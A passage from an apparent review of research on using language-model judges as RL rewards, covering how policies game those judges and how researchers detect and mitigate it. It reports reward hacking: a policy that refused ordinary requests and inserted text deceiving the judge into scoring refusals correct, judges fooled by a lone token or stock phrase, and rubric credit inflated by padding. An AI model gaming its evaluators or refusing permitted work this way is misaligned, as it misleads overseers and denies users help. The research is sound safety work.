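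When a question has a known answer, the judge can compare the response with it. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues at Meta and two universities did this in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) for problems whose answers are equations, matrices or similar objects. Rule-based checkers often fail to recognize the many forms the same answer can take. Training with such a checker raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score across the team's benchmarks from 13.3 to 16.3. Training with an off-the-shelf GPT-OSS-120B as the judge raised it to 31.8.

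A 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to check answers did worst, and the score of the policy trained with it fell to 9.5. This checker agreed with human graders on 83% of a set of difficult cases, compared with 95% for GPT-OSS-120B. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B more than doubled its score. The choice of checker hardly mattered when most of the training answers were plain numbers.

### Training the judge

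Aggarwal and colleagues also trained a judge by reinforcement learning, then used that judge as the reward for training a policy. They call the method RLLM (reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model) and describe it as a special case of RLAIF, citing Lee and colleagues among others.

Their main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and Qwen3-32B as the judge. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each of a set of math problems, and GPT-OSS-120B marked each solution correct or incorrect. These labeled solutions provided a balanced set of 18,774 examples for training the judge. For each example, the judge read the problem and solution, reasoned in writing and gave a verdict. It was trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the label and 0 if not. The trained judge then scored the policy's solutions to 3,000 other problems without seeing reference answers,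 and the policy was trained on those scores, also with GRPO.

| Source of the policy's reward | Average score in five math competitions |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 |
| Best of three conventional reward models | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Qwen3-8B's solutions | 40.4 |
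| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's solutions | 43.4 |

Most of the improvement came without training the judge. Using a prompted Qwen3-32B as the judge raised the policy's score by 6.7 points, and training the judge added another 1.5. In one of the five competitions, the policy scored higher with the prompted judge (31.0) than with the trained one (27.5). Training the judge took 128 GPUs, twice as many as training the policy.

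The judges trained on other models' solutions did slightly worse than the prompted judge, even though they had become more accurate on solutions like those in their training data. This resembles staleness in reward models. An off-the-shelf judge can also fail on unfamiliar responses, but it has not been fitted to a narrow set of responses.

Training the judge did not help when it was as small as the policy. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy barely changed, and the policy averaged 37.8 with the trained judge and 38.8 with the prompted one. The researchers conclude that the judge needs to be considerably more capable than the policy for training it to help. But the prompted Qwen3-1.7B did improve a policy that started as the same model, as PaLM 2 XS had done in Google's helpfulness experiment.

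For open-ended requests, the team used only an untrained judge, again Qwen3-1.7B, and had it compare the policy's responses in pairs. On AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which GPT-4o compares responses, the policy's length-corrected win rate rose from 37.5% to 43.9%. Training with the better of two conventional reward models raised it to 43.0%. Comparing every pair among eight responses in both orders takes 56 judge calls. A version that compares one randomly chosen response with the other seven takes 14.

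### Adding a judge to a program-checked reward

A judge can also supplement a reward that comes mainly from a program. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) studied requests with constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. A policy can satisfy such a constraint without properly answering the request. To try to prevent this, the researchers added a bonus of 0.1 when a response met at least one constraint and its judge score was above that judge's average. One judge was the starting policy and the other was a stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

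They compared both with their own method, CALIF, which uses no judge. CALIF measures how likely the response is under the starting policy, given the request without the constraints. A response earns the bonus if this likelihood falls between those of two reference responses, one written with the constraints and one without. If the likelihood is above that range, the reward is zero, because very predictable text is often repetitive.

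CALIF beat both judges on 10 of 11 metrics for Tülu 3 8B, an open model, and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B. The judges generally did better on rated response quality:

| Average response quality (1–10) | Tülu 3 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 5.23 | 4.95 |
| Starting policy as judge | 4.64 | 5.23 |
| Stronger judge | 5.43 | 5.32 |

That metric favored the judges, because GPT-5.6 Sol rated the responses with the same prompt the judges had used during training. The stronger judge had a modest advantage over the self-judge, leading on 6 of 11 metrics for Tülu and 8 of 11 for Qwen.

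The experiment is weak evidence of how a full judge reward would have performed. The bonus was small, and it was the same for a response just above the judge's average as for an excellent one, so most of the information in the judge's scores did not reach the policy.

### What developers say they use

Two Chinese developers describe rewards of this kind in the technical reports for their main models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself now grades the responses using rubrics, and DeepSeek trains it by reinforcement learning to grade as well as to answer. The company says that this requires little human annotation and makes the scoring very robust. Like d-RLAIF, this method needs no separate reward model, but its judge is neither frozen nor off-the-shelf.

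DeepSeek uses these rewards to train specialist models for different fields. It then trains the final model to imitate more than ten of them, so the judge's scores affect the released model only indirectly.

Moonshot AI described a related approach a year earlier in *Kimi K2* (2025). Its reinforcement learning combined rewards for verifiable tasks with a "self-critique rubric reward mechanism", in which the model learns from evaluating its own outputs. Moonshot presents this as a way to extend training to open-ended tasks.

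## What happens when a policy is optimized against a judge (2025–2026)

A frozen, off-the-shelf judge never needs retraining, but a policy can still learn to exploit its flaws. Unlike staleness, this reward hacking can happen without any drift in the policy's responses. The judge may overrate confident language from the start, for example, and training then reinforces any response that happens to exploit that flaw. Because the judge is frozen, its flaws remain throughout training.

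Google's experiments showed only mild signs of this, the stray periods and spaces at the end of summaries. Policies trained with RLHF and RLAIF produced these errors, so they are weak evidence about judges in particular.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that many judges, including GPT-4o, sometimes marked a response correct when it contained only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase.

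### Weak and strong judges

The closest test of heavy optimization against a d-RLAIF-style judge comes from the data company Scale AI. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was a prompted off-the-shelf model, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses but played no part in training.

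Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit. They calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. For example, if the newly credited criteria had a total weight of 20 and all three models rejected criteria weighing 13, the share was 65%.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
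| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel considered about two thirds of the policy's new credits undeserved. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did not help. The share of undeserved credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

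The weak judge still improved the policy for a while. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the policy reached 0.319 and stayed near that score.

There is good evidence that using a stronger judge reduces grading errors, but it does not eliminate them. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the same kinds of mistake. For example, they credited a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

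The two judges differed much less when tested on fixed responses. GPT-4o-mini scored about 76 out of 100 for accuracy when measured against medical experts and 75 against scientific experts, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 on both. A gap of four to six points separated the judge whose training run went wrong from the one whose run kept improving. Google's judge was no larger than the policy, which looks risky for longer training.

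### Stopping early and dropping criteria

If quality peaks partway through training, the simplest remedy is to stop there, but the training judge's scores cannot be used to find that point. In the GPT-4o-mini runs, those scores were highest at or near the end of training, long after the panel's scores had peaked.

A held-out judge from another model family can reveal the peak, and since it grades only occasional samples, it can be an expensive model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and graded them every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost at least 20 times as much per token.

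Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs no second judge. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, sampled responses y to a question x, and averaged this difference over the tokens:

Δ = log π(y | x, no rubric) − log π(y | x, rubric)

Δ is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy becomes almost as likely to write such responses without seeing the rubric as with it. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping when Δ peaked would have given a panel score at most 0.13 percentage points below the best, while the version that GPT-4o-mini rated highest was 0.45 to 1.81 points below it.

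Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues proposed in August 2026, instead changes the target during training by ignoring a random share of the criteria at each step. It scores all 16 responses to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time. The method needs no extra judge calls.

| Held-out judge's score, 8-billion-parameter policy | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
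|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria kept | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the policy trained with half the criteria finished 16.4 points below its peak, compared with 21.5 points for the standard run. Stopping the standard run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about ten points above the later average of either dropout run. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

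The smaller gains in medicine may be noise, because the team ran almost every setting only once. They repeated one, which used a 4-billion-parameter policy and dropped half the medical criteria. Its two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, while the run that kept all the criteria averaged 23.2.

### What a rubric leaves out

Accurate grading does not help if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the model it started from. When the panel models judged responses using the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the starting model on 78.4%.

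| Panel's rating without the rubric (1–7) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content, so the policy had a much stronger incentive to add material than to check it.

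The size of this reversal depends partly on how the researchers worded their prompt. When they asked the models to judge without the rubric, they told them that a long list with several errors should score below a short, accurate answer. No people compared the responses. On HealthBench questions, the policy's overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

Neither of the team's early-stopping signals would have detected the problem, because both measure progress on the same rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, both kept improving until near the end of training. A held-out judge needs different instructions as well as a different underlying model.

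*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in medicine and traces much of it to the weighted sum. With a sum, a policy can leave out the crucial advice and make up the points by meeting several easy criteria. The paper proposes grouping related criteria and giving credit only when a response satisfies the whole group. If the three criteria in the earlier ibuprofen example formed one group, response A would keep its reward of 1, while B and C would drop from 0.375 to 0.

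The study measured appropriateness with physicians' criteria that the training rubrics did not include. Ordinary rubric training cut a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss, and having the judge score the whole list of criteria at once recovered nearly 40%. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing. The full method, which also rewrites each group and adds a condition that voids the group's credit, reached 36.8. That is still well below the untrained model's score, though the trained policy covered more of what the questions called for.

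Google's judge gave one overall score, so the policy could not collect points criterion by criterion, but it could still raise its score through anything the judge overlooked or overrated.

### Responses that deceive the judge

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, who tested reasoning judges, used almost the same probability-weighted reward as d-RLAIF, with scores from 0 to 9. But they fine-tuned their main judges, Qwen3 models, to imitate the scores of GPT-OSS-120B rather than using them off the shelf. They also used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge for the finished policies.

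The first group of judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave scores without reasoning. Most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from the judge used in training, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell sharply. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but every policy eventually hacked its judge.

A KL penalty didn't prevent this either. The team tried four weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with the largest judge, and the policy hacked the judge each time. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* likewise found that a stronger penalty restored appropriateness only once the policy had stopped learning. These results may understate the penalty's effect in Google's runs. GRPO enlarges small differences in reward, so a tiny gain in score can outweigh the penalty. Google's version of REINFORCE did not rescale rewards this way, so a penalty of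 the same weight was probably more restrictive.

At first, judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained with fine-tuned judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters earned high scores from both the training judge and the reference judge. The reference scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The researchers found the reason by reading 100 responses from one of these policies, which was based on Llama-3.1-8B. The policy refused ordinary requests and added text that misled the judge into treating the refusals as correct. The judge's prompt already contained a warning about responses written to game the score. The researchers tried several stronger warnings on the reference judge, and none worked.

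The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares each response with a baseline model's. This policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, ahead of Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the difficult technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, also deceived GPT-4.1 and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. A held-out judge is therefore a useful check but can't replace reading the responses.

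The reasoning judges' success with the reference judge depended on first being trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained without that step agreed with GPT-OSS-120B almost as well on fixed responses (85.1 against 85.9 on a 100-point agreement scale). But policies trained against it hacked it in the ordinary way, scoring high with it and poorly with the reference judge. Imitating the reference judge's reasoning may have passed on some of its blind spots, which would explain why the same deception worked on both.

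One of the team's smaller experiments came closer to d-RLAIF because it used Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning. This judge's scores for the policies rose quickly, but the reference judge's scores improved only a little.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Testing a judge in advance can show which worthless responses it accepts, but not which of them a policy will learn to produce. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a study from November 2026, proposed a simple predictor called exposure:

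exposure = N · p · a

N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow a given pattern, and a is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With N = 256, a pattern with p = 4% and a = 60% produces about 6.1 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern with p = 0.3% and a = 90% produces about 0.7, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner.

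The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on math problems against seven judges and tracked 14 patterns of worthless response. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure, but it was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of them.

The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. Under GRPO, an undeserved reward produces a larger advantage when most of the other responses to the same problem fail. Early in training, a rewarded response had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

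These were small models with deliberately planted flaws. Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses followed any of the patterns, so the team added examples of the patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data. These examples made up about a quarter of the data in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in six further runs. In all six, exposure again predicted which pattern the policy exploited first. Three control runs without planted examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The study therefore gives good evidence about which existing habit a policy will exploit first, but little about how often such habits arise on their own.

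Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found similar results when they deliberately added flaws to the judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they gave responses a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It did so sooner when the feature was more closely associated with good responses early in training.

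Measuring exposure before training takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues used about 12 GPU-hours for their audits and 175 for the main experiment. But the method requires a list of patterns to look for, which is harder to make for open-ended writing than for math answers.

Fixing one flaw at a time helped little. The team repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, and the policy exploited a different pattern in each. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that had originally taken over first, but exploitation started only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Replacing the judge with xVerify, a half-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to check answers, worked better. xVerify accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.
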